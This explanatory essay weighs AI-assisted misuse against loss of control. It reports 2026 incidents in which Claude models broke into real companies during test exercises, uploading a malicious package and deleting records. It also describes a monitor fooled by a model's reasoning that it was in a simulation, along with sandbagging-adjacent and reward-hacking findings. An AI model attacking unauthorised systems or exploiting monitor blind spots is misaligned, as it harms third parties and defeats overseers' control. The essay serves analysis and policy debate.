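| How poxviruses disable immune defences | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | None |
| Venoms as a source of painkillers and other drugs | Helped build a catalogue of toxins and software to optimise them | Little |
| Redesigned toxins for a national research programme | Helped with the research and co-wrote progress reports | Little |

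Anthropic found that the users were working scientists who had accessed Claude from countries where it is not offered, and banned their accounts. It did not claim that any of them intended harm. All five projects could have had a peaceful purpose, such as a vaccine, a drug or early warning of a pandemic. The company was more suspicious because the chikungunya work was to be done at a military research institute, and because the scientist redesigning toxins told Claude to keep the descriptions in the progress reports vague. Neither detail proves that a weapons programme exists, since armies also pay for vaccine research and scientists have other reasons for secrecy.

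Even a scientist's honest account of the work might not reveal its purpose. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the organisation behind much of the Soviet biological weapons programme, thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

Three of the five projects went ahead largely unhindered. Anthropic had designed its filters to stop novices from recreating known weapons, and these scientists were experts working on new compounds or on weakening a virus. Some news reports made the cases sound more sinister, and the filters more effective, than they were. The Greek news site Enikos, for example, wrote that Anthropic had blocked several attempts by people who might have been trying to use pathogens as weapons.

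The amount of help also varied. Anthropic thinks the bird flu researcher got mainly clerical assistance, because the weaker models can't do expert-level biology. Getting a complete grant application in an hour saves time, but it doesn't provide the expertise needed to make a virus. When the company checked 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It does not regard the five cases as evidence that a biological threat assisted by Claude is imminent.

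### Why some experts worry more about skilled teams

Filippa Lentzos, a specialist in science and international security at King's College London, thinks the most serious concern today is organisations and states that already have experienced scientists and secure laboratories. She argues that AI strengthens their existing expertise but doesn't remove the need for it. Enikos, which reports her views from an analysis in The Guardian, says that she, like Tucker, considers information only one part of the problem, since a team also has to test what it makes and produce it in quantity.

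According to a University of Cambridge article on AI and biological threats, how much AI helps depends on the stage of the work, people's existing skills, and their "absorptive capacity", meaning their ability to put new knowledge to use. AI may help most with design, but every design still needs repeated real-world testing. This fits the laboratory trial in which novices with AI did no better on the core tasks than novices without it.

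Righetti's model of lone attackers offers a rough check on Lentzos's view, although it leaves out the states and larger organisations that worry her most. If AI doubled the laboratory success rate of biologists with PhDs, it would add about 0.006 expected releases a year, compared with only 0.0007 if it doubled the rate for people without a science degree. To add as much risk through the second group, AI would have to raise their success rate about tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. This is possible because people who start with almost no ability have more room to improve. Lentzos's ranking is therefore a judgement about current AI models, and better ones could change it.

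Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, also thinks today's chatbots have added relatively little to the danger. He expects this could change with models built specifically for biological research, according to Enikos.

In 2025, the Indian authorities announced a suspected plot in which a doctor and others had allegedly asked chatbots and AI search tools about ricin, a poison. Enikos reports that it remains unclear whether the answers were of any real help.

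### Rockets, drones and stolen data

Anthropic's investigators found clearer signs of harmful intent outside biology. They describe a group in northern Yemen that used several copies of Claude in place of software engineers while developing a guided rocket. One copy wrote code, another checked it and a third did research. The group's test launch apparently failed, and they returned to Claude within hours to find out why. A small team of freelancers in Russia used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones that could select targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. The freelancers had tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto circuit boards. Both groups already had hardware and relevant skills, as in Lentzos's account of biology.

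AI has made the most visible difference to computer crime. In one theft, a criminal took login credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of the work. Anthropic says that individuals now run campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. This claim is more concrete than the official statements about AI and cyberattacks, but it is still a judgement, because the investigators could not observe the same criminals working without AI. The criminals wanted data and ransom money, and Anthropic links no deaths to their attacks.

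No biological attack made possible by AI is publicly known. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* gives this as one reason informed people still disagree about the danger. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* also reports no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own, bought materials for one or released a pathogen. Armies, however, already use AI to help choose targets.

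### AI systems that broke into real companies

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a system it was testing had escaped its test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other* (2026). Anthropic then searched records of about 141,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had entered real outside systems. In August it found a fourth, which dated from January.

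In September Anthropic published a much fuller analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. All four incidents happened during "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model was told that it had no internet access, but an outside contractor had mistakenly left the connection open when setting up the exercises. The instructions also didn't specify which computers the model was allowed to attack. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours, without the filters that Anthropic puts on its public models.

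In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most software written in Python. Fifteen systems installed the package before PyPI removed it less than an hour later. One of them leaked a credential that the model used to get into a security company's database.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was similar to the fictional target's. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated system, then stopped when it recognised that the system was real. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

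### Whether the model knew

In its first account, on 30 July, Anthropic said it thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models had described the internet as part of a simulation in their written reasoning. By September, the company had decided that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based only on what it had written.

Anthropic's researchers restarted models partway through the recorded runs and changed the evidence they saw. When the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking at much the same rate. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual pieces of evidence to copies of Mythos 5 that had not seen the rest of the task. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real, which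 suggests that the model in the original run had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue the task.

Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. The research model had decided to stop, but that decision looks less reassuring because it kept attacking in most reruns.

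Anthropic concluded that the behaviour was misaligned, meaning that it departed from what the developers wanted. It faulted the models for biased reasoning and for recklessness in pursuit of a task. But the models tried only to complete the exercise, and they never coordinated with other AI agents or tried to hide what they had done.

Two further incidents show that this can also happen without a contractor's mistake. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test that deliberately gave it access. In September 2026, a research model at OpenAI gained limited internet access, and the company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November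 2026) reports that such training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

### The sceptical reading

Sceptics can explain most of this without supposing that AI systems have dangerous aims. Developers told a model to hack, told it that everything was simulated, switched off its filters and left it connected to the internet, and it then hacked a real target. McKerchar argues in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, published by the security company Sophos, that the OpenAI incident was more about containment than about a new kind of attacker, and that ordinary security practice still determines the outcome. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* points out that none of the attacks would have happened without prompting.

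Anthropic agrees with much of this, since it thinks that properly isolated test environments would have prevented all four incidents. But if Mythos 5 had simply been misinformed, better information should have changed its behaviour in the reruns, and only unmistakable evidence did. A human security tester who saw strong signs that a target was real would be expected to stop and ask. Misinformation is a much better explanation for the behaviour of Opus 4.7, which did respond when told more about what it was allowed to attack.

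The suspicion of marketing is harder to assess. Anthropic judged its own models more harshly in its second account than in its first, which one would not expect in an advertisement. It also published the full record of the worst run and gave METR wide access to investigate. But the company was judging its own product, and it uses the incidents to support its call for a coordinated slowdown in AI development.

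Outsiders also lack a complete count of such incidents. In August, Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asked the company how many times in the past year the models it used internally had acted outside their authorised limits (Casar, 2026). He later complained in a letter that it had not told him. Anthropic's September report partly answers the question. A search of about 481 million records found no other case as severe as the four, but the report gives no total for milder ones.

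### From break-ins to catastrophe

An AI system could cause a catastrophe by escaping control only if it can do enormous harm, it persistently pursues goals that people don't want, it has an opportunity to act, and people fail to stop it. If each of these four conditions had a 30% chance of being met, given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be 0.8%. At 70% each, it would be 24%. Nobody has measured these probabilities, and expert estimates of the overall risk differ widely.

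The incidents show that AI systems can break into ordinary companies and keep working towards a goal for many hours, but their methods were not especially advanced. Anthropic's July account reported no use of complex vulnerabilities. To kill very many people, an AI system would have to do something comparable using a disease or essential infrastructure, and none has been seen to do that on its own. The second International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts published in February 2026, judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. This improvement has been observed, but it is an inference that it will continue until AI systems can cause a catastrophe. Several more capable models have come out since the report.

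**Persistent unwanted goals.** This step has the least evidence. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the model was trying to finish its assigned task, and it stopped when the run ended. Bostrom and others have argued that a system with almost any ambitious goal has reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, because both make success more likely. The Mythos 5 run fits the part about resources, since the model tried to get money and accounts, without being asked, to help it complete the exercise. It showed no sign of seeking them for any other purpose. Anthropic also cites its own experiments in which a model that learned to cheat in badly designed training tasks went on to misbehave more seriously elsewhere. This is evidence that training can produce unwanted tendencies more general than the original fault, but not that it can produce a lasting plan against human interests.

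The evidence about opportunity is stronger. The first three incidents comprised six runs out of about 141,000, or one in 23,500, but in most of the 141,000 the model may have had no route to the internet. When the researchers simulated the Mythos 5 incident, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Those figures may overstate the real-world rate, since the newer models acted only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated. Even so, the difference between one in 23,500 and 80% suggests that such break-ins have been rare mainly because models seldom have the opportunity.

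Homeland Security Newswire warns that AI agents with broad research goals, access to outside tools and little supervision might take dangerous steps that nobody requested. Internet access still gives an agent far less than access to a laboratory would, and whether agents will get that access depends on decisions that laboratories and companies have yet to make.

**Failure of correction.** People stopped the worst of these incidents from spreading, and OpenAI's pause shows that a developer can halt its most advanced work for 11 days. But nobody noticed Anthropic's incidents as they happened, and the January one went undiscovered for about seven months. The company's pre-release tests had also given no sign of misbehaviour this serious.

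AI monitors can unexpectedly miss misbehaviour when they read a model's written reasoning. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning repeatedly described a simulation. With the reasoning removed, the same monitor flagged about 50%. As far as the researchers could tell, Mythos 5 had not been trying to deceive anyone, but a system that was could exploit the same weakness. The International AI Safety Report also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. However, Anthropic's newer live monitors reliably catch the kind of behaviour seen in the incident, and a filter in one of its products would have blocked two-thirds of the actions in the Mythos 5 run. In reruns, the model often tried again with a slightly different action, which the filter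 usually blocked too.

Nobody in these incidents tried and failed to shut a model down, so the claim that a future system would successfully resist still rests on argument. Developers can also fail to correct a model for more ordinary reasons. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained one version with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible, and another without them. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on safety tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably made the model's behaviour worse. In a later experiment, more training of this kind reduced the average score for biased reasoning from 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale of 1 to 10. The released version scored 4.1.

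## Arguments for putting human misuse or advanced AI first

No AI system has caused a catastrophe by escaping control, and nobody is known to have used one to start an epidemic. People who want governments to focus on one of these dangers therefore have to argue from partial evidence. Some experts think both get too much attention.

### Attackers who already exist

Putting human misuse first requires few new assumptions. Some people already want to kill large numbers of others, and dangerous diseases already exist, so the danger grows if making a weapon takes less skill. An AI system can contribute by following instructions, even if it has no goals of its own.

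According to Fortune (2026), Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates wrote in his January 2026 annual letter that a non-government group might use open-source AI tools to design a biological weapon, and called this "an even greater risk than a naturally caused pandemic".

The influenza of 1918 and Covid-19 together killed more than 70 million people in 108 years, an average of about 670,000 a year (or 460,000 if Covid-19 came from a laboratory and only the influenza counts as natural). Righetti's model gives 14,000 expected deaths a year from lone attackers and very small groups, even though it assumes more AI help than any published trial has found. Gates's claim also covers larger groups, and modern medicine would have saved many of the people who died in 1918, but he could still be right only if the risk is much higher than Righetti's estimate.

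The economist Noah Smith is more alarmed. On his blog, Noahpinion, he imagines a rejected teenager in 2029 who asks an AI model without safeguards to help him destroy the human race. The model in the story is obedient and has no plans of its own, so even a complete solution to loss of control would leave this danger in place. Smith gives AI-enabled bioterrorism about a 10% chance of bringing down civilisation and a 30% chance of causing world-changing destruction, though he says the figures are off the top of his head and gives no time period. For comparison, the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 0.8% chance that an engineered disease would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100.

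Smith's best argument is that AI might design a vaccine within hours, but people would still have to distribute it and vaccinate billions while the disease spread. He is less convincing when he argues that a disease could end civilisation because Old World diseases killed perhaps 90% of the people in the Americas. Those deaths took several diseases and many decades, and war and forced labour added to the toll. His evidence that AI can already design better viruses comes from viruses that infect bacteria.

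David Manheim, who runs a research group on long-term risks, told Transformer that there is so little terrorism because most people don't want to commit it. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, but attacks by biologists remain extremely rare.

Neither Gates nor Smith wants to ignore AI. Gates also wrote that there is "no upper limit on how intelligent AIs will get", according to NDTV Profit's *Bill Gates Raises Alarm Over AI's Potential Role In Bioterrorism*. Much of the dispute about misuse and loss of control is now about which danger from AI to work on first.

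### A new kind of adversary

Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at three times the risk from engineered pandemics. He counts only disasters from which humanity would never recover. A disease is badly suited to causing one because it cannot plan and stops spreading when it runs out of people it can reach. Survivors on a remote island could rebuild. A hostile AI system more capable than humans could find out and try to stop them.

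Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped found modern AI research, argues that AI itself has begun to act as an adversary. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026), he said that AI agents had escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and had tried to avoid detection. He called such autonomous action the central threat in an interview published in The Straits Times as *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*, and described the destruction of humanity as an extreme possibility.

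Bengio has also said that developers are building AI systems "that have their own goals", according to Yeni Safak's *Canadian AI pioneer warns of human extinction threat*. This goes further than the evidence, because the agents he described to the Security Council were trying to complete tasks that people had given them, as Claude was in Anthropic's incidents. In his speech, Bengio listed misuse by terrorists, the concentration of power and loss of control as global threats, without ranking them.

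Barnett and Scher (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, rank advanced AI above human misuse in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They expect that people will lose control by default if companies soon build AI that far surpasses humans. They argue that nobody understands how such systems work or has a robust way to steer them, and that the likely outcome is human extinction.

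Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts that the risk is real but rejects theoretical arguments that it is inevitable or even probable. The usual argument is that gaining power helps with almost any task, so a system trained on many tasks will learn to seek power. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei replies that this assumes a single-minded system, whereas AI models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from. He accepts a milder argument, that AI systems develop many strange behaviours, some of which will be persistent and some destructive, and that a very capable system might have one that is both. Amodei has a commercial interest in AI development continuing, but the milder argument best fits the incidents of 2026.

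### The case that ordinary harms matter more

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think both camps exaggerate. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will change society as earlier general-purpose technologies did, slowly and under human control. On that view, the risks that deserve most attention are job losses, inequality, mass surveillance, a weaker press and the concentration of power. These arise when people and organisations use AI for their own ends, as factory owners used machines in the Industrial Revolution.

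They call catastrophic loss of control a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show it to be zero. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The true chance was always either 0% or 100%, and better measurements showed which. A 10% chance of nuclear war within a decade is different, because no measurement today could show whether the war will happen.

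Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the danger mainly because organisations test a technology in minor roles before trusting it with major ones. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible stole them, its makers would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory. The Mythos 5 break-in is evidence against relying on this, because Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed anything so serious. But people did find the fault and start correcting it, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects six of their claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits.

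A speculative risk can still deserve a response. Astronomers responded to the asteroid YR4 by measuring its path more closely, and Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to pay for the equivalent research on AI. They consider bioterrorism no more an "AI risk" than an "internet risk", since restricting access to dangerous materials works against attackers whether or not they use AI.

### Why Amodei thinks the dangers are linked

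Amodei builds on Joy's 2000 essay, starting from the premise that mass killing requires both motive and ability. A person able to make a dangerous virus has probably trained for years and has a career to lose, so Amodei expects few such people to want to use one. A powerful AI model could give the same ability to someone with nothing to lose.

A simple example shows how much this would matter. Suppose there are 1 million skilled people, each with a 1 in 10 million chance of being willing to attack, and 100 million unskilled people, each with a 1 in 1 million chance. If only the skilled people are able to attack, the expected number of people both willing and able is 0.1. If AI makes everyone able, that number rises about a thousandfold, to about 100, while the number of able people rises only about a hundredfold.

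Righetti's model assumes the opposite, that biologists with doctorates are the most likely to attempt an attack, partly because they expect to succeed. The two views are compatible if unskilled people have the motive but don't try because they expect to fail. AI would then do more harm than Righetti's figures imply, because it would remove these people's reason for not trying. Hardly any data exist on either point, and both men rely heavily on the same few cases, such as the suspected sender of the anthrax letters.

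Amodei thinks the best objection to his view is that violent loners may not want a weapon that could infect them, takes months of patient work and doesn't resemble the military fantasies many of them have. He calls this "very flimsy protection", because terrorist groups have shown patience before and a rare motive has to appear only once. Still, he would bet that an attack won't happen as soon as one becomes widely possible. He also worries substantially more about governments and other powerful organisations using AI to seize or keep power than about small groups using it to kill.

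Human misuse and uncontrolled AI are linked, but a remedy for one doesn't always work for the other. A company can train a model to refuse requests about weapons and still fail to control what the model does on its own. Other remedies could help with both, because an uncontrolled system might use the same diseases or software as a terrorist, and defences against those would work against either.

### Comparing expected deaths

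The simplest way to compare the dangers is to multiply the probability of each by the number of people it would kill. Righetti's 14,000 deaths a year is a reasonable starting figure for misuse. The question is then how likely human extinction from AI would have to be to cause the same expected loss. With eight billion people alive, the answer is

14,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.00000175,

or 1.75 in a million a year. Over 75 years that adds up to 0.013%, or about 1 in 7,600. Anyone who thinks the probability of extinction from AI this century is higher than that should, on this measure alone, consider it the larger danger.

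Most published estimates are far above that level. Ord's 10% for existential catastrophe is about 760 times as high, though it includes outcomes in which people survive. Estimates for a smaller disaster give a similar result. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, assuming slow progress. That is at least 16 million expected deaths, or about 213,000 a year. Some of the 2% must come from terrorists using AI, but the two dangers would be equal even if loss of control accounted for only a fifteenth of the 2%.

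The figure for misuse may be too low because it is a median, and the average of Righetti's simulations without AI help was about four times the median. If the same ratio holds with AI help, the expected toll is closer to 60,000 deaths a year and the break-even probability rises to 1 in 1,800. That is still well below the published estimates for AI.

### Discounting numbers with little support

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation. Nobody can estimate the probability of losing control over AI from past cases, as an insurer does with car accidents, or from an exact model, as a poker player does. Forecasters' estimates often differ by several powers of ten, and the effects of each policy are just as uncertain. They also argue that a democratic government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

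The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that governments have to act on rough expert judgement, because it is often all there is and doing nothing is also a decision. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers estimated about 1 in 100. Two of the shuttles' 135 missions ended in disaster, so the engineers' rough figure was close. But the engineers knew the shuttle well, and nobody has comparable experience of AI systems that surpass people.

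A middle course is to use the estimates but give them less weight. Suppose a forecaster says the risk of extinction from AI is 1 in 100 over 75 years, and a sceptic who distrusts all such arguments started from 1 in a million. If the sceptic gives both figures equal weight on a scale of powers of ten, the result is 1 in 10,000, which is just below the break-even point of 1 in 7,600, so misuse now comes first.

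The result reverses again if the sceptic treats misuse in the same way. Biological attacks by non-state actors killed five people between 1968 and 2025, or about 0.09 a year. The midpoint between that and 14,000 on the same scale is about 35 deaths a year, which lowers the break-even probability to roughly 1 in 3 million. This discount is surely too severe, because a short record is weak evidence about rare disasters. But Righetti's figure depends on guesses too, so a sceptic who discounts only the AI numbers decides the result in advance.

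### Counting future generations

Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born. Counting ten future people for each person alive today, or about 600 years of births at the present rate, raises the loss from extinction from 8 billion lives to 88 billion and lowers the break-even probability to about 1 in 84,000. An epidemic that kills 2.5 million people hardly changes the size of later generations, so counting future people favours work on AI.

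The effect is much smaller if an engineered pandemic could also end humanity. Righetti's AI-assisted scenario has a 1% chance of an epidemic each year, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that one such disaster in 10,000 would lead to extinction or permanent ruin. Together, these figures give a one-in-a-million risk of that outcome each year. This adds 8,000 expected deaths a year among people alive today, or 88,000 lost lives if future people are counted.

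| Expected deaths from misuse | People lost in an extinction | Break-even risk from AI over 75 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 a year, without AI help | 8 billion | 1 in 53,000 |
| 14,000 a year, with AI help | 8 billion | 1 in 7,600 |
| 14,000 a year, plus pandemic extinction | 8 billion | 1 in 4,800 |
| 14,000 a year | 88 billion | 1 in 84,000 |
| 14,000 a year, plus pandemic extinction | 88 billion | 1 in 11,500 |

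If the future is large enough, ordinary deaths become negligible in the calculation and only the two extinction risks matter. The break-even figure is then 1 in 13,300, which is the assumed extinction risk from pandemics over 75 years. That figure is only as reliable as the assumed 1 in 10,000 behind it. People who value the distant future therefore need to know which danger is more likely to kill everyone, and Righetti's estimate of deaths in ordinary epidemics does not help them determine that.

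### Tiny chances of vast harm

This reasoning can lead to an absurd conclusion. If the future might contain 10 million billion people, a one-in-a-billion yearly chance of extinction means an expected loss of 10 million lives a year, about 700 times the expected loss from Righetti's attackers. Someone could justify almost any sacrifice by describing a large enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger talks a man out of his wallet by promising a reward large enough to outweigh the man's doubts, however strong they are.

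Ignoring every probability below some limit, such as one in a million, can hide a serious combined risk. A thousand separate dangers of one in two million each would all fall below that limit, but together they amount to a 1 in 2,000 chance of disaster.

Price accepts the objection in principle but denies that it applies to AI, because the probabilities experts give are far from tiny. That is a fair answer for anyone who trusts the estimates even slightly, but it does not help someone who thinks the real probability is one in a billion.

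Price's own rule is that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be before people take it seriously. As a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk of extinction from AI, he suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights. It is unclear what should count as a "flight" for AI, but if it is a year, the break-even figure of 1.75 in a million is more than 17 times his limit. The rule applies equally to engineered pandemics, so it gives a reason to take both dangers seriously but not to put either first.

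### What extra money can achieve

Money can sometimes save more lives when spent on the smaller danger. People who compare causes therefore usually consider tractability (how much of a problem extra effort would solve) and neglectedness (how little others already do about it) as well as size. Suppose the risk of extinction from AI is 1 in 1,000 over 75 years, or about 107,000 expected deaths a year, and misuse causes 14,000 expected deaths a year. If $100 million would reduce the AI risk by a thousandth, it would save about 107 lives a year. If the same money would reduce deaths from misuse by a twentieth, it would save 700.

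Nobody has measured how much work on human misuse or on advanced AI reduces the risk of catastrophe. Laboratories can test whether a mask or a vaccine works, but researchers disagree about how they would recognise a way to control an AI system more capable than humans. This favours work on misuse, at least for funders who want to see results.

Smith thinks AI-enabled bioterrorism is neglected because most commentators discuss jobs and prominent safety advocates concentrate on superintelligence. Governments neglect it less. Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million in public funding. Canada and Germany have given CAN$300 million to LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded to develop trustworthy AI. The two amounts are similar, and both are small compared with what companies spend on making AI more capable.

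### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Critics of the AI safety movement often argue that warnings about extinction draw attention away from present harms such as biased decisions, false information and job losses. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI destroying humanity, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups' headlines differed in topic but not in style.

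The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people rated as more likely than extinction whatever they had read.

One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the study's many comparisons. The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. A rough calculation from that result suggests a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely.

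These experiments tested a narrower question than the one critics raise, because they measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines. Discussion of extinction could still crowd out other subjects in newspapers and parliaments, where space and time are limited, even if no reader became less concerned about those subjects. Gilardi concluded, in a statement from the University of Zurich, that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

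Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings about extinction have not led to sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raised more concern. Campaigners might therefore do better to talk about jobs, even if extinction is the greater danger.

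### What each measure reduces and what it costs

| Measure | Danger it mainly reduces | Danger it leaves | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pandemic preparedness | Epidemics from any source | Nuclear attacks and most cyberattacks | About $31 billion a year worldwide |
| Safeguards on AI models | Misuse by people who depend on those models | Models without safeguards, and loss of control | Close to 5% of running costs for some models |
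| Fissile-material security | Nuclear terrorism | Almost everything else | Roughly $500 million a year for the main US programme |
| Limits on AI development | Loss of control and AI-assisted misuse | Attacks without AI | Delayed benefits and more concentrated power |

The figure for preparedness is a 2022 estimate by the World Health Organization and the World Bank. If the spending prevented a tenth of the 14,000 deaths from misuse, each life saved would cost about $22 million. If it also prevented a tenth of the 670,000 deaths a year from pandemics like those of the past century, the cost per life would fall to under $500,000. The threat of bioterrorism therefore adds little to the already strong case for preparedness.

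Safeguards on AI models are cheap by comparison. Anthropic runs a filter that blocks answers about biological weapons, and Amodei says it accounts for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. No law requires companies to keep such filters, so a competitor can save money by removing them. A company's filter also does nothing to stop misuse of a downloaded model that lacks one, like the model in Smith's story. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a model often can't tell whether a request is harmful, since the same persuasive email might be used for advertising or fraud.

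For biology, they would put the main defences at the point where an attacker has to buy something. Amodei also supports compulsory screening of DNA orders, but only as an addition to safeguards on AI models. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled a test order that they should have stopped.

Securing uranium and plutonium reduces only one danger, but governments can complete the work in a given country by removing the material. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips in a similar way, by tracking where they are and keeping them from terrorists and hostile small states. It also proposes guarding the files that contain the most capable models.

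Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the comparison holds. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that controls on nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and worked as well as they did only because enriched uranium is so hard to make. The methods for building AI are widely known, and they think models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. If so, restrictions would delay access by a few months. That would be useful if defenders used the time to prepare, but it would not keep a dangerous ability out of terrorists' hands for long.

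Bengio wants governments to license the most advanced AI, require its makers to carry liability insurance and make them show independent experts that a system is safe before they train it. Barnett and Scher go further and want countries to build the means to halt AI development worldwide. They rate four possible paths by how much of each danger would remain:

| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting harmful regime |
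| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Build the means to halt AI, then halt it | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US government project to dominate AI | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, much as in 2025 | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| States threaten to sabotage each other's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and the halt scores well partly because they assume that countries manage to agree on and enforce it. In the second row, a government that kept powerful AI to itself could make terrorism less likely but leave the risk of losing control as high as before.

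The harm a halt would do depends on what AI would otherwise achieve. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would have prevented 1% of those deaths, a one-year halt would result in 600,000 more deaths, and it is justified only if it lowers the probability of extinction by at least 1 in 13,300. Barnett and Scher think a halt might have to last decades. At the same rate, a 30-year halt would have to lower the probability of extinction by about 1 in 440. Someone who accepts Ord's 10% would think a 30-year halt well worth it, while someone who starts from the sceptic's one in a million would reject even a one-year halt.

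Some measures are worth having on either view, such as the early-warning systems, whistleblower protections, AI incident reporting and risk research that Narayanan and Kapoor list. They expect AI to help defenders at least as much as attackers, especially in computer security. Amodei is somewhat hopeful about defence in computer security but not in biology, because a disease spreads by itself while people have to organise detection, vaccines and treatment. Until that changes, he wants to rely mainly on preventing attacks.

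Governments have been slow to act even where experts agree. Narayanan and Kapoor think one reason is that better defences need many agencies, hospitals and companies to act together, whereas a president can order restrictions on a few AI companies. Manheim told Transformer that the vast majority of what should be done about biological risk has nothing to do with AI. In 2025 the Trump administration laid off nearly a quarter of the staff of the US Department of Health and Human Services, which would lead much of the country's response to an epidemic.
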